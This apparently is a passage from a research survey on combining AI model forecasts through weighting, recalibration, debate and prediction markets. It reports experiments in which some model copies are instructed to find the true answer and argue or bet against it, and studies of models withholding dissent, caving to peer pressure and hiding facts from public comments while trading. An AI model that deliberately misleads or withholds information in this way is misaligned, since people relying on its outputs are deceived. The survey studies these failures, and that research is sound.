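Peng and colleagues learned the weights on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of models matched or beat the best single model. Of all 1,121 pairs, 28% did so, compared with 6% when the two forecasts were simply averaged. Larger teams were hardly better, with teams of three succeeding in 12 groups and teams of four or five in 11.

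The weights here don't have to add up to one, unlike those in an ordinary weighted mean, which are divided by their total. In nine of the groups, the best pair's weights add up to only 0.66 to 0.80. In one of these groups, the weights were 0.45 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.23 for Mistral Large, which would turn two forecasts of 70% into 48%. The rule therefore scales down the probability of yes as well as balancing the two models. The five groups with the most notable gains are all among these nine.

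Much of the gain in those groups therefore seems to come from recalibrating a shared lean towards yes. In the running example, the same rule could reach 50% with just two biased members by giving them weights that sum to 0.71.

Peng and colleagues also tested a second rule, and its results support the same conclusion. It learns weights for the models' log-odds, so when both models lean towards yes, it can move the combined forecast towards 50% but never below it. In the group with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large, both rules combined the same 28 pairs of forecasts. The first rule beat the best single model with 27 of the pairs, and the log-odds rule with only 2.

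The lean may be weaker in newer models. In the other seven groups, which contain only models from 2025 and 2026, the best pairs' weights add up to about one. But these groups also answered different questions, which could explain the difference.

Peng and colleagues argue that recalibration can't account for most of their results. They applied Platt scaling to each weaker model separately, and the best of these recalibrated models matched the best pair in only two groups. This suggests that a second model adds something. But the comparison favoured the pairs because there were many more to choose from, with 136 pairs against 17 single models in the largest group. Peng and colleagues also didn't recalibrate the average of a pair, which would have shown how much the separate weights contributed.

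### Recalibration without any good members

The most direct evidence that recalibration can work when no forecaster is calibrated comes from tests on single models. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied Platt scaling to seven models. The Brier scores of the four models not specially trained for the task fell by 0.077 to 0.102, closing most of their gap with the three trained models. The trained models, which were better calibrated to begin with, improved by at most 0.007. Recalibration hardly changed how well any model ranked more likely cases above less likely ones.

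The correction only works while the bias stays the same. Suppose the developer in the standing example has learned to turn 69% into 50%, and an update then makes all hundred members calibrated. They now forecast 50%, which the old correction turns into 31%. Weights learned from past accuracy can also go out of date, but any weighted mean is still 50% when every member forecasts 50%.

*When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) makes a more general version of this objection. The right correction depends on how correlated the members are and how often events happen, and both can change after the developer has fitted the correction. The paper proposes a payment scheme that gives members a reason to report honestly, but in its tests a recalibrated mean did almost as well. The recalibrated mean missed 0.9% and 4.7% of cases on two network-intrusion datasets and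 19.1% on a card-fraud dataset, while the payment scheme missed 0.9%, 3.9% and 17.1%.

The bias may also differ between kinds of question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adds a separate adjustment for each source of questions, because its model tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on those from an economic database. Each separate adjustment is based on fewer outcomes, so *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) blends a correction for each kind of question with an overall one. The specific correction gets half the weight once 50 outcomes of that kind are available.

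### What an accurate minority can add

Recalibration cannot separate events that the ensemble gave the same forecast. Suppose an ensemble gives every event 70%, but half the events have a 50% chance and the other half a 90% chance. Overall, 70% of them happen, so the ensemble is perfectly calibrated and recalibration changes nothing. Its average Brier score is 0.21. Five members that gave each kind of event its correct probability would score 0.17, and no recalibration of the majority's forecasts could match that score.

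A minority is therefore most valuable for what it knows about particular events. The five in the standing example know only the overall rate, which recalibration can learn from outcomes without them. The elite forecasters in the human tournament were skilled at judging particular events. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* reports a small gain from AI skill of this kind. Its method starts with probabilities from outside the language model and learns when to bring in the model's own forecasts. On 4,974 questions used during development, this improved the score to 0.0732, from 0.0757 for recalibrating the outside probabilities alone.

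None of these experiments combined forecasts from a majority that had a known shared bias and a minority that did not. A fair test would use the same past outcomes to weight one mean towards the minority and to recalibrate another mean that leaves the minority out, then compare the two on new questions. If they did equally well, the ensemble would not have needed its calibrated members.

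## Can debate bring a wrong majority round to a right minority?

None of these rules lets the members communicate. A minority with information about an event could share it, and the majority might then change its forecast without anyone having to work out beforehand which members were right.

Researchers use "debate" for two procedures. In peer debate, which Yilun Du and colleagues introduced for language models in 2023, each member first answers alone and gives its reasoning. It then reads the other members' answers and reasoning alongside its own and answers again. After one or more of these rounds, the members vote. In judged debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two debaters argue for opposing answers. Both make a short argument in each round, and from the second round on they can reply to each other. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker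 model, reads the exchange and picks a winner.

### What discussion adds to a vote

A group may do well after a peer debate simply because the debate ends in a vote. To separate the effect of debating from the effect of voting, *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debates among five copies of a model with a vote on the copies' first answers, using seven tests on subjects from arithmetic to medicine.

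| Method | Average accuracy, Qwen2.5 7B | Average accuracy, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Two rounds of debate, then a vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five rounds of debate, then a vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, the gap between voting and two rounds of debate comes entirely from arithmetic, where voting was right 99% of the time and debate 76%. On the other six tests, the two methods were within 0.2 points of each other. For Llama, voting still beat debate by about 2.5 points when arithmetic was left out.

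Choi and colleagues explain the results with a model in which each member's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, one colour per answer. The member answers by drawing a ball at random. After each round, it adds one ball for every answer it heard. Suppose three of a member's ten balls stand for the right answer, and it hears five answers that each have a 30% chance of being right. Its expected belief in the right answer after the round is

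(3 + 5 × 0.3) / (10 + 5) = 30%,

which is what it was before. One discussion may raise the belief and another may lower it, but the average stays put. This holds if the members it hears are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. If they are not, individual beliefs can drift, but a measure of the whole group's belief still has an unchanged expectation.

A vote, by contrast, amplifies its members' lean. If five independent members are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. If discussion makes all five agree without changing each member's 60% chance of being right, the group is right only 60% of the time. When each member is right 30% of the time, the vote is right 16% of the time and the unanimous group 30%. Discussion can therefore beat voting when most members are usually wrong, even if nobody makes a good argument. Experiments in *Misinformation Propagation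 in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) fit this pattern. Debate did better than voting only when most members were misinformed. With one misinformed member, it was never significantly better, and it was worse on a set of ethics questions.

The urn model leaves out the main reason for holding a debate, because its members count answers and ignore the arguments for them. A correct proof therefore carries no more weight than a wrong guess. Choi and colleagues also tried an idealised debate, using an answer key to make each copy keep the right answer once it had given it. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 83%, six points better than voting. Two practical versions, which held members to the majority's answer or pulled them toward it, reached 75% and 76%, but they would only make a wrong majority harder to shift.

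### How often does the minority prevail?

Some wrong majorities switch to the right answer during debate. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, gave small teams of models logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. The models discussed one character at a time. A model that started in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. A model that started in a wrong majority ended with the right answer 34.4% of the time if it was Gemini 2.5 Flash, 30.0% if it was GPT-5 mini and 3.6% if it was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These rates are for individual models, not whole majorities, and some of the models may have found the mistake themselves instead of learning it from a dissenter.

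The share of four-character puzzles that the teams solved completely rose from 17% to 69%, and the share of eight-character puzzles rose from 3% to 36%. Some of the improvement may be due to GPT-5, which settled ties, and some to the extra reasoning the models did while going through the characters one by one. A model working alone for as long might have improved too.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, got much less encouraging results on ordinary test questions. They formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Two rounds of debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups on common-sense questions, in seven on the MMLU exam and in four on school mathematics, though many of the changes were small enough to be chance. The two groups with one strong member and two weaker ones come closest to a good minority facing a worse majority.

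| Group and test | Vote before debate | Vote after debate | GPT-4o mini alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini and two Llamas: common sense | 66.2% | 64.4% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4o mini and two Llamas: MMLU | 65.0% | 68.0% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o mini and two Llamas: mathematics | 88.4% | 92.8% | 93.2% |
| GPT-4o mini and two Mistrals: common sense | 62.4% | 59.4% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4o mini and two Mistrals: MMLU | 65.8% | 58.8% | 82.6% |
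| GPT-4o mini and two Mistrals: mathematics | 90.2% | 87.8% | 93.2% |

After debate, the group came close to its best member's performance only in mathematics, and only with the Llama models. Across the experiments, models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A model was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other member shared it. Telling the models that only correct answers would earn a payoff did not make them keep their correct answers more often.

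In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) counted how often minority members changed sides in panels of three or seven models. The researchers instructed some members of each panel to hold a true view of a science or technology topic and the others a false one, with one side ahead by a single member. The panels read a debate on a question about the topic, then discussed the question.

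| Panel | Right minority members who gave up their answer | Wrong minority members who corrected theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Being right helped minority members hold out in panels that mixed models, but not in panels made up of one model. The difference between the two kinds of panel is statistically clear only for panels of seven. Diversity may not be the whole explanation, because the mixed panels also included different, sometimes more accurate models. Majority members seldom switched. In same-model panels of three, 8.2% of them did, compared with 25.1% of minority members. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 5.1% of majority members and 53.8% of minority members switched.

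*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports debates among GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,754 questions. After two rounds, 686 questions still had a two-to-one split, and the lone member was right on 25.5% of those. The share was 47% on a test of common sense, 21% in school mathematics and 14% on questions about what a pronoun refers to. These figures leave out dissenters who had already persuaded the others or given in, so they don't measure how often a minority converts a majority.

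### When a correct minority grows

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out when a small correct minority grows and when it disappears. In their model, a member who disagrees with the majority it sees withholds its dissent with probability *c* and states the majority's answer instead. Having done so, it comes to believe that answer with probability *a*. Otherwise it says what it thinks, and members who see others disagree may reconsider. Let γ be the rate at which reconsidering turns wrong answers right, minus the rate at which it turns right answers wrong. The minority grows only if

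(1 − *c*)γ > *ca*,

which means that *c* must be below γ/(γ + *a*). If γ is 0.6 and *a* is 0.5, even a tiny correct minority eventually wins, provided that members withhold their dissent less than 55% of the time. If reconsidering is as likely to lead away from the truth as toward it, γ is zero. Complete candour would then keep the minority from shrinking, on average, but would not make it grow.

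To test this, the researchers gave each model in a team a different part of the evidence. They measured withheld dissent by also asking each model for its answer in private. On three of four task sets, teams gained less from discussion the further their withholding exceeded the threshold. Models withheld less when told that a lone correct dissent was worth more than agreement. When the researchers replaced every public answer with the majority's, the gain from discussion almost vanished.

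Teams whose majority was wrong recovered more often than the formula predicted, and they did so when one member's private evidence reached the others. Reasoning models mostly shared evidence for their own answer and withheld the rest. GPT-4o mini, a weaker model, shared more of the decisive evidence and gained more from discussion.

Allies also help a dissenter, but the number needed depends on the model. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), each model faced seven peers, some of which could be allies against a wrong answer. Small models, with up to 4 billion parameters, adopted the wrong answer 28% of the time with no ally, 25% with two and 3.5% with four, a majority of the peers. Models with at least 27 billion parameters did so only 7% of the time with no ally, and less often with each ally added. Larger models may therefore be more receptive to a small minority, but a dissenter in these groups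 of eight needed far fewer allies than the five calibrated members would need in an ensemble of a hundred.

Members who give in to the majority leave little trace of their earlier view. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that, on questions where models had first given the right answer a probability of 90%, peer pressure raised the probability they gave a wrong answer from 6% to 85%. A developer who wants to know whether there was a minority therefore has to save the forecasts made before the discussion.

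Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that neither a group chat nor mutual critique reliably made teams of AI agents behave as safely as a single agent. Appointing a safety lead and giving every agent a written safety specification did achieve this. This suggests that a member who notices a problem also needs the authority to act on it.

### Proofs and probabilities

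Debate suits mathematics because a dissenter can point to a mistake in a calculation and the others can check it. Dissenters can rarely offer such decisive evidence against a forecast. If five members say 50% and ninety-five say 70%, neither side can prove the other wrong about a particular event, and the outcome won't settle the disagreement either.

Suppose that in each round of discussion every member of the running example moves halfway to the group's mean. After one round, the ninety-five move from 70% to 69.5% and the five from 50% to 59.5%. The mean stays at 69%. After a few more rounds every member forecasts about 69%, and the disagreement that might have warned a developer is gone. If the five instead adopt the majority's view, the mean rises to 70%.

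The five would do better to present a record. If 50 of the last 100 such events happened, that result is about 6,000 times as likely if each event had a 50% chance as if each had a 70% chance. A majority that weighed this properly would revise its forecast. But a developer could use the same record to recalibrate the forecasts without any debate. Debate is more useful when a member knows a fact about the event itself, such as a candidate's withdrawal that morning, because the others can check it.

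### Deliberation on forecasting questions

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested discussion on 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament. Groups of three models made forecasts, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, then forecast again. Mixed groups had one copy each of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the others had three copies of one model. Members either all had the same background information or each had a different part of it. The group's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

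| Group | Information | Log loss before | Log loss after | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Mixed models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| One model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| One model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Lower log loss is better, so the mixed groups improved and the same-model groups got slightly worse. An improvement of 0.02 is small, about what a group would gain by giving the actual outcome 51% instead of 50% each time. Only one of the four changes is statistically significant, and it would narrowly miss the usual threshold after a correction for running four tests. But the same-model groups also had a second look at each question and did not improve, so if the gain in the mixed groups is real, it probably came from reading different views.

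Dividing the information among the members made little difference, although it should have made discussion more valuable by giving each member something to tell the others. But this was a weak test, because the information may not have been worth sharing. It consisted of an AI model's summaries of Metaculus comments, and having it did not noticeably improve the models' first forecasts. Schneider and Schramm also saw no consistent change in calibration after discussion, so any gain in the mixed groups does not appear to come from removing a shared bias.

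### One honest debater and a judge

Judged debate could help a minority because the number of supporters on each side wouldn't matter. The ninety-five and the five would each send one debater, and the judge would hear equally from both. A single honest debater might be enough to persuade the judge. A debater who wants to win will look for the weakest step in the opponent's argument, so the judge has to follow only the dispute about that step rather than work out the whole answer. This assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one.

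*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a version of this question on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five combinations of models, adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals added no measurable improvement.

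Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible, since a critic that makes the same mistakes as the judge cannot correct them. The results also come from tasks where a judge could check the solution, which it cannot do with a forecast.

Carro and colleagues studied judges who already had a view. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a little-known technology and another argued for a false one, in three turns of at most 100 words each. About half of the human judges started with a mistaken view. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate, but it hardly changed, from 51% to 49%, when they questioned a single model that argued for one answer. However, judges who dropped their first opinion and guessed at random would be right 50% of the time, and with about ninety judges, 58% is not clearly better than that.

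Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The researchers also told some judges to hold a false view of the topic. Among these judges, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8% and GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%. A model that sticks to a view it was told to hold may only be following instructions, so these figures are weak evidence about biases that come from training.

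He and colleagues provide the closest evidence on what happens when a judge shares the debaters' bias. They had GPT-4o read debates among three models and decide whether to overturn the majority. It overturned the majority 164 times, 70 rightly and 94 wrongly, so the group would have done better without a judge. The researchers blame blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debaters, though it may just have been a poor judge of arguments.

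They also trained a small statistical model to decide when to overturn the majority, using features of each debate such as how often members endorsed the minority's reasoning. It overturned 48 majorities and was right about 39 of them. In school mathematics it sided with 11 of 16 correct dissenters and never wrongly overturned a majority, but on common-sense questions it sided with only 3 of 54 correct dissenters. It had to learn from debates whose right answers were already known.

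If a developer picked the judge at random from the hundred members in the running example, there would be a 95% chance that the judge's own forecast was already 70%. To avoid this, the developer would have to know which five members were calibrated, and could then use their forecasts directly without a debate.

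## What happens when AI models trade with one another?

In a market, nobody has to choose a judge. If the five are right more often than the price implies, they win money from the majority and gain influence over later forecasts. Begin and colleagues compared this process with debate on the same kind of questions.

### Honest and misleading copies

Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B traded with an LMSR dealer on the two-answer TruthfulQA questions. Each question had three rounds of trading, and each copy saw the current price before its turn. A copy bet only if its stated confidence was higher than the price of its chosen answer, and it staked a share of its money equal to the difference. For example, a copy with 90% confidence in an answer priced at 60% staked 30% of its money. Each copy started with $100 and carried its winnings and losses through 50 questions.

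The researchers told some copies to work out the true answer and bet against it. In the debates, these copies argued for the answer they thought was false. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals.

| Honest copies out of ten | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 67.6% ± 5.2 | 74.0% ± 2.3 |
| 5 | 59.2% ± 6.7 | 67.3% ± 4.7 |
| 2 | 58.8% ± 2.7 | 50.0% ± 11.3 |
| 1 | 59.6% ± 5.7 | 44.0% ± 4.5 |

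One copy answering alone was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The market therefore limited the loss of accuracy when most copies were misleading, while debate with a single honest copy did worse than guessing. But the honest copy did not restore the market's accuracy, and it would have done better answering alone.

The methods differ clearly only in the last row, since their intervals overlap in the others. The market results come from five trials and the debate results from three. Begin and colleagues also report exactly 67.6% ± 5.2 for a market of ten honest copies, but elsewhere they give 68.0% and 70.4% for such markets. It is therefore unclear how much the first misleading copy worsened the market's result.

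The betting rule may explain part of the market's resilience, because it gives the biggest bets to the copies that disagree most with the price. The copies were nearly always 90% to 100% confident, whether or not they were right. Suppose two copies are 95% confident in opposite answers and the price starts at 50%. The first stakes $45 and raises the price of its answer to 68%. The second then sees its own answer at 32%, stakes $63 and raises that answer's price to 64%. If a third copy that agreed with the first had traded before the second, it would have staked only $27.

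Kelly bettors also stake more when they disagree more with the price, but this rule favours dissenters more than Kelly does. Each member stakes the Kelly amount multiplied by one minus the price of the chosen answer, which reduces stakes less for buyers of the unpopular answer. In the standing example, if the hundred members had equal money and all traded under this rule, the price would be 68%, compared with 69% under Kelly betting.

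### When the misleading copies stopped betting

Another version of the experiment added a rule that cancelled a misleading copy's bet whenever the price of the true answer was above 65%. The rule cancelled a little under half of the misleading copies' trades. It raised accuracy from 58.4% to 75.2% with one honest copy, and from 55.2% to 77.2% with two.

The program withdrew the misleading copies when the market was already right, which is when their bets would have done the most harm. It needed the correct answer to do this. Begin and colleagues describe the withdrawal as adversaries deterring themselves, since overturning a confident price in an LMSR market is expensive, but the copies did not make the decision.

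This is clearest under the strictest version of the rule, which cancelled a misleading copy's bet unless the price of the true answer was 40% or lower. LMSR prices for two answers normally start at 50%, so the misleading copies could bet only after honest trading had moved the price toward the wrong answer. They missed 87% of their trades, and the market with one honest copy was again right 75.2% of the time, roughly as often as an honest copy alone, given a margin of error of nearly eight points.

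### Misleading traders and biased ones

The misleading copies are a poor stand-in for the ninety-five. A copy that finds the true answer 70% of the time and bets against it will be wrong 70% of the time, so it should lose money quickly. The ninety-five believe their forecasts and win half their bets, so they lose money much more slowly. A market that relies on transfers of wealth would therefore take longer to correct them.

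Debate probably has the opposite problem. A sincerely mistaken member might accept a good argument, but a copy told to argue for the false answer has instructions not to. The comparison may therefore favor markets over debate more than it would with a sincerely biased majority.

The honest copies were just as overconfident, so they weren't a calibrated minority either. Gho and colleagues reported that an earlier system's accuracy was up to 10% higher than that of a single answer from a model. That system used arguments as well as prices, so the gain may not have come from its market-like features.

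### Combining separate facts

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) studied traders who each held part of the answer. Three models were given £1,000 each and traded with an LMSR dealer on whether a company would meet its profit target. Whether it did depended on whether sales in three countries, A, B and C, had passed a threshold. Sales in each country had an even chance of passing, and the traders' combined knowledge was always enough to determine the answer.

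In the easiest version, the company meets its target if at least two countries pass, and each trader knows about one country. The first trader knows that A passed, which makes the chance 75%, and moves the price there. The second knows that B passed and can tell from the price that A did too, so it can move the price to 100%.

In the hardest version, the answer is yes only if exactly two countries pass, and each trader knows about a different pair. All three have passed, so the answer is no. The first trader sees that B and C passed, knows nothing about A and sets the price at 50%. The others can infer that B and C did not both fail, because the price would then be zero. The second trader sees that A and C passed and also leaves the price at 50%. If C had failed, the second trader would have known the answer, so the third can infer that C passed. The third trader already knows that A and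 B passed, so it should move the price to zero.

Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets with eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini.

| Difficulty | Each trader knows about | The answer is yes if | Median price of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One country | At least two pass | Almost 100% |
| Medium | One country | All three pass, but one has failed | Almost 100% |
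| Hard | One country | All three pass, and all have | 73% |
| Very hard | Two countries | Exactly two pass, but all have | 50% |

Some markets failed very badly, which the medians don't show. In the very hard version, more than 19% of markets ended with prices that implied near certainty in the wrong answer. Across all four versions, the average Brier score was 0.266, slightly worse than the 0.25 that would result from leaving every price at 50%.

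More capable models did better. In April 2026 Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the average Brier score fell to 0.149. These models found the answer more often in the three easier versions. In the very hard version they failed about as often as the earlier models, but their prices tended to stay near 50% instead of moving close to the wrong answer, so their forecasts were still better.

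Letting the traders post public comments made no detectable difference, although three honest comments would have settled any of these questions. The traders seem to have withheld information, since in 99% of markets their public comments were on average shorter than the private reasons they gave for their trades. Unlike debaters, traders who can profit from a fact have a reason to keep it quiet until they have traded on it.

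More rounds of trading and instructions to plan ahead didn't help either. Galanis also ran 1,728 markets in which the traders first read a summary of what had worked in earlier ones, and again found no detectable improvement. These null results are not very precise because the study had only twelve teams of traders. Comments could have reduced average log loss by about a third without producing a detectable difference.

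Combining facts is a different problem from correcting a shared bias. Galanis's traders started with accurate information and failed when they could not work out what others knew. In the standing example, there is no hidden information to work out. Ninety-five of the hundred members say 70% out of habit, and they would still have no evidence for it if all hundred revealed everything they knew.

The two problems call for opposite behaviour. Galanis's traders needed to treat each other's trades as evidence and adjust their estimates accordingly. If the five calibrated members did that, they would take the majority's buying as a sign that 70% was right. A model that is good at learning from prices could therefore be worse at correcting a biased price.

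### Does the money reach the better models?

Galanis found that more capable models earned more, and that a model earned less when its team was more capable overall. But every trader started each market with a fresh £1,000, so good traders could not build up influence. Only four of the twelve teams mixed different models. Each model also always traded in the same position, and position affects profits too.

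In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, Qian (2026) let money build up over 40 rounds of betting among three copies of Claude Opus 4.8. They bet in a parimutuel market, where all stakes go into a pool and those who backed the winning outcome share it in proportion to their bets. Each copy received a reading of the same fact. The first copy's readings were always correct, the second's were wrong 10% of the time and the third's were wrong 25% of the time. The first copy ended with at least 99.9% of the money in all five runs.

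Theory predicts this result. If all three had bet by the Kelly rule, the first copy's money would have grown by about 38% relative to the second's in every round, or about 440,000-fold over the 40 rounds. The advantage is much smaller in the standing example, where the five's money would typically grow about 33-fold relative to the majority's over 40 questions, raising their share from 5% to 63%.

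Qian's copies didn't bet so carefully, which made luck more important. In a separate test, two copies with identical information should have finished with equal money, but in two of the four usable runs they did not. Copies often staked all their money, and a copy that lost such a bet could never recover. Staking everything is safe only for a trader whose information is always correct.

A better trader can also profit without correcting the price. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), five copies of Qwen3-14B and one other agent traded an asset. Every such market produced a bubble, in which the price rose well above the asset's worth. When the sixth trader was Gemini 3 Flash, it made more money by exploiting the others' strategies, and the market became more volatile.

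A trader's wealth may not mean that they improve forecasts, but this concern applies less to prediction markets. Someone who can resell an asset may profit by guessing what others will pay next, even if the price is absurd. A prediction-market contract ends in a fixed payment, so this strategy becomes harder as the payment date approaches.

Models can correct prices well when they know what an asset is worth. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market with language models and noise traders. As models replaced noise traders, the price moved steadily closer to the asset's true value. A model's effect depended on how aggressively it traded on a mispricing, and this one trait explained how the models ranked when they did all the trading.

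In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated classic economic experiments with models in place of people and got worse results. Buyers and sellers both posted prices, and the markets reached the efficient price more slowly than human ones or not at all. Traders in experiments of this kind usually know only what a good is worth to them, which could explain the difference between the two studies. Neither study gave most of the traders a shared bias.

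### Do models bet more when they have a real advantage?

The five calibrated members' influence depends on how much they bet as well as how accurate their forecasts are. The Kelly rule helps them because they disagree most with the price and so bet the most. This works only if traders bet according to their edge, the difference between the price and the true probability. Traders can't observe that edge, so they have to rely on the difference between the price and their own forecasts.

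Models can bet more when they are more likely to be right. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max stake an invented currency on whether other models would answer mathematics and logic questions correctly. Their predictions were right 74% of the time when they staked 1,000 coins or less, and 99% of the time when they staked at least 40,000. But every bet was at even odds, so higher confidence always meant a higher expected profit. In a real market, a model that is 99% sure of an outcome priced at 99% has no reason to bet on it.

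In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four models bet against market prices on football matches. Grok's stakes correlated strongly with its confidence (0.85) but only weakly with the edge it thought it had over the market (0.13). The paper calls this Kelly-like, but Kelly stakes depend on the edge. Claude came closer to Kelly staking, betting more on outcomes it thought the market had underpriced, even unlikely ones. Those bets tended to lose, which made Claude the only model to lose money overall.

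Most bets against the market did badly, whichever model made them. The models won between 21% and 40% of these bets, and only Grok made a profit on them, from five bets. The tournament had only 104 matches, so the ranking of the models could easily change in another tournament. The poor results of betting against the market are more credible than the ranking, since the market was probably the better forecaster.

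There is a statistical reason to distrust one's largest disagreements with the market. Suppose the price typically misses the true probability by 5 points and a model's forecast misses it by 10, with independent errors. When the two differ, the share of the difference that is a real edge is on average

5² / (5² + 10²) = 20%.

When a model estimates its edge at 20 points, the real edge is therefore about 4 points on average. If the model sizes its bets for a 20-point edge, it will stake far too much.

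Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Forecasting* how costly this can be. They replayed an AI agent's archived forecasts for Polymarket bets under different betting rules.

| Betting rule | Trades | Return |
|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast with an apparent edge | 58 | −10.7% |
| Same total, with stakes proportional to the apparent edge | 58 | −55.5% |
| $10 on each trade that passed a set of risk checks | 42 | −4.7% |
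| A quarter of the Kelly amount on those same trades | 42 | +15.9% |

The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than always forecasting 50%, so many of the largest apparent edges must have been mistakes. The best rule excluded trades with low confidence or stale prices and limited the size of the rest. With 42 trades, some not yet settled, a few results could account for its profit. The loss from betting in proportion to the apparent edge is easier to believe, because the statistical argument gives a reason to expect it.

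Other tests also show that models bet too much. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), many models lost all their money with full Kelly betting. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment in which six leading models each traded $10,000 on Kalshi for 57 days, and all six lost between 16% and 31%. The models often ignored written advice about risk but stayed within limits built into the software.

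Trading too often is a related problem. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed four events from Kalshi. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, lost 2.77% of its money, while a program that traded at random lost 0.13%. The model lost slightly less per contract than the random program (5.3 cents against 6.2), but it traded 25 times as many contracts.

The usual remedy is to bet only part of the Kelly amount. *KellyBench* (2026) notes that Bill Benter, a successful professional gambler, did this to allow for errors in his estimates. In a biased ensemble, however, a rule that reduces bets when a forecast is far from the price would restrict the five calibrated members most. They disagree with the price more than the other members do, and only their disagreement is justified.

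### Learning when to stake more

A model can instead learn from its results when its disagreements are worth backing. Luo and colleagues trained a small network for each model that read the model's internal state on a question and set its wager, which was also its weight in the combined forecast. The payout was

*w* × (model's score − others' score − *cw*),

where *w* is the wager and *c* is a constant that makes large wagers expensive. The best wager is the model's expected advantage over the others divided by 2*c*, or zero if it expects to do worse.

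In one test, eight copies of a medical model answered research questions, and for each question one copy chosen at random received a relevant abstract. A simple average of the eight was right 67% of the time, while an average weighted by their wagers was right 87% of the time, about the same as a copy answering alone with the abstract. Among these experiments, this is the clearest case of one better-informed member outweighing a large majority.

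Luo and colleagues also ran a test closer to the standing example. They built forecasting problems in which extra evidence often made the correct forecast less certain, so the informed copy gave less confident forecasts than the others. Weighting copies by confidence did worse than a simple average because it favoured the uninformed copies. The learned wagers always gave the informed copy the most weight. With four copies, they reduced the typical error in the combined probabilities from 33 points to 9.

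With twelve copies, the error fell only from 41 points to 24. The wager networks could make a wager very small but not exactly zero, so the wagers of the eleven uninformed copies probably added up. The same problem would arise with five calibrated members in a hundred.

These tests made the good member easy to recognise, since a network only had to detect whether its model had received extra evidence. A biased model may have no internal sign that its forecasts are too high. The gains were smaller when the models differed in skill rather than in evidence. On a medical exam, the simple average was 76.5% accurate and the best single model 79.8%, while wagers raised accuracy to 81.2%. Weighting the average by confidence lowered its accuracy to 74.4%, because weak models were often overconfident.

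The networks also learned from questions with known answers. A developer with such answers could use them to recalibrate the average, but Luo and colleagues did not compare the networks with a recalibrated average when most members shared a bias.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments put a sincerely biased majority and a calibrated minority in the same market. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, offers a good starting point for such a test. In that study, language models traded on events with a known probability, and Maresca recorded each trader's own estimate. This design lets a researcher compare the price directly with the true probability, without waiting for hundreds of outcomes to reveal a bias.

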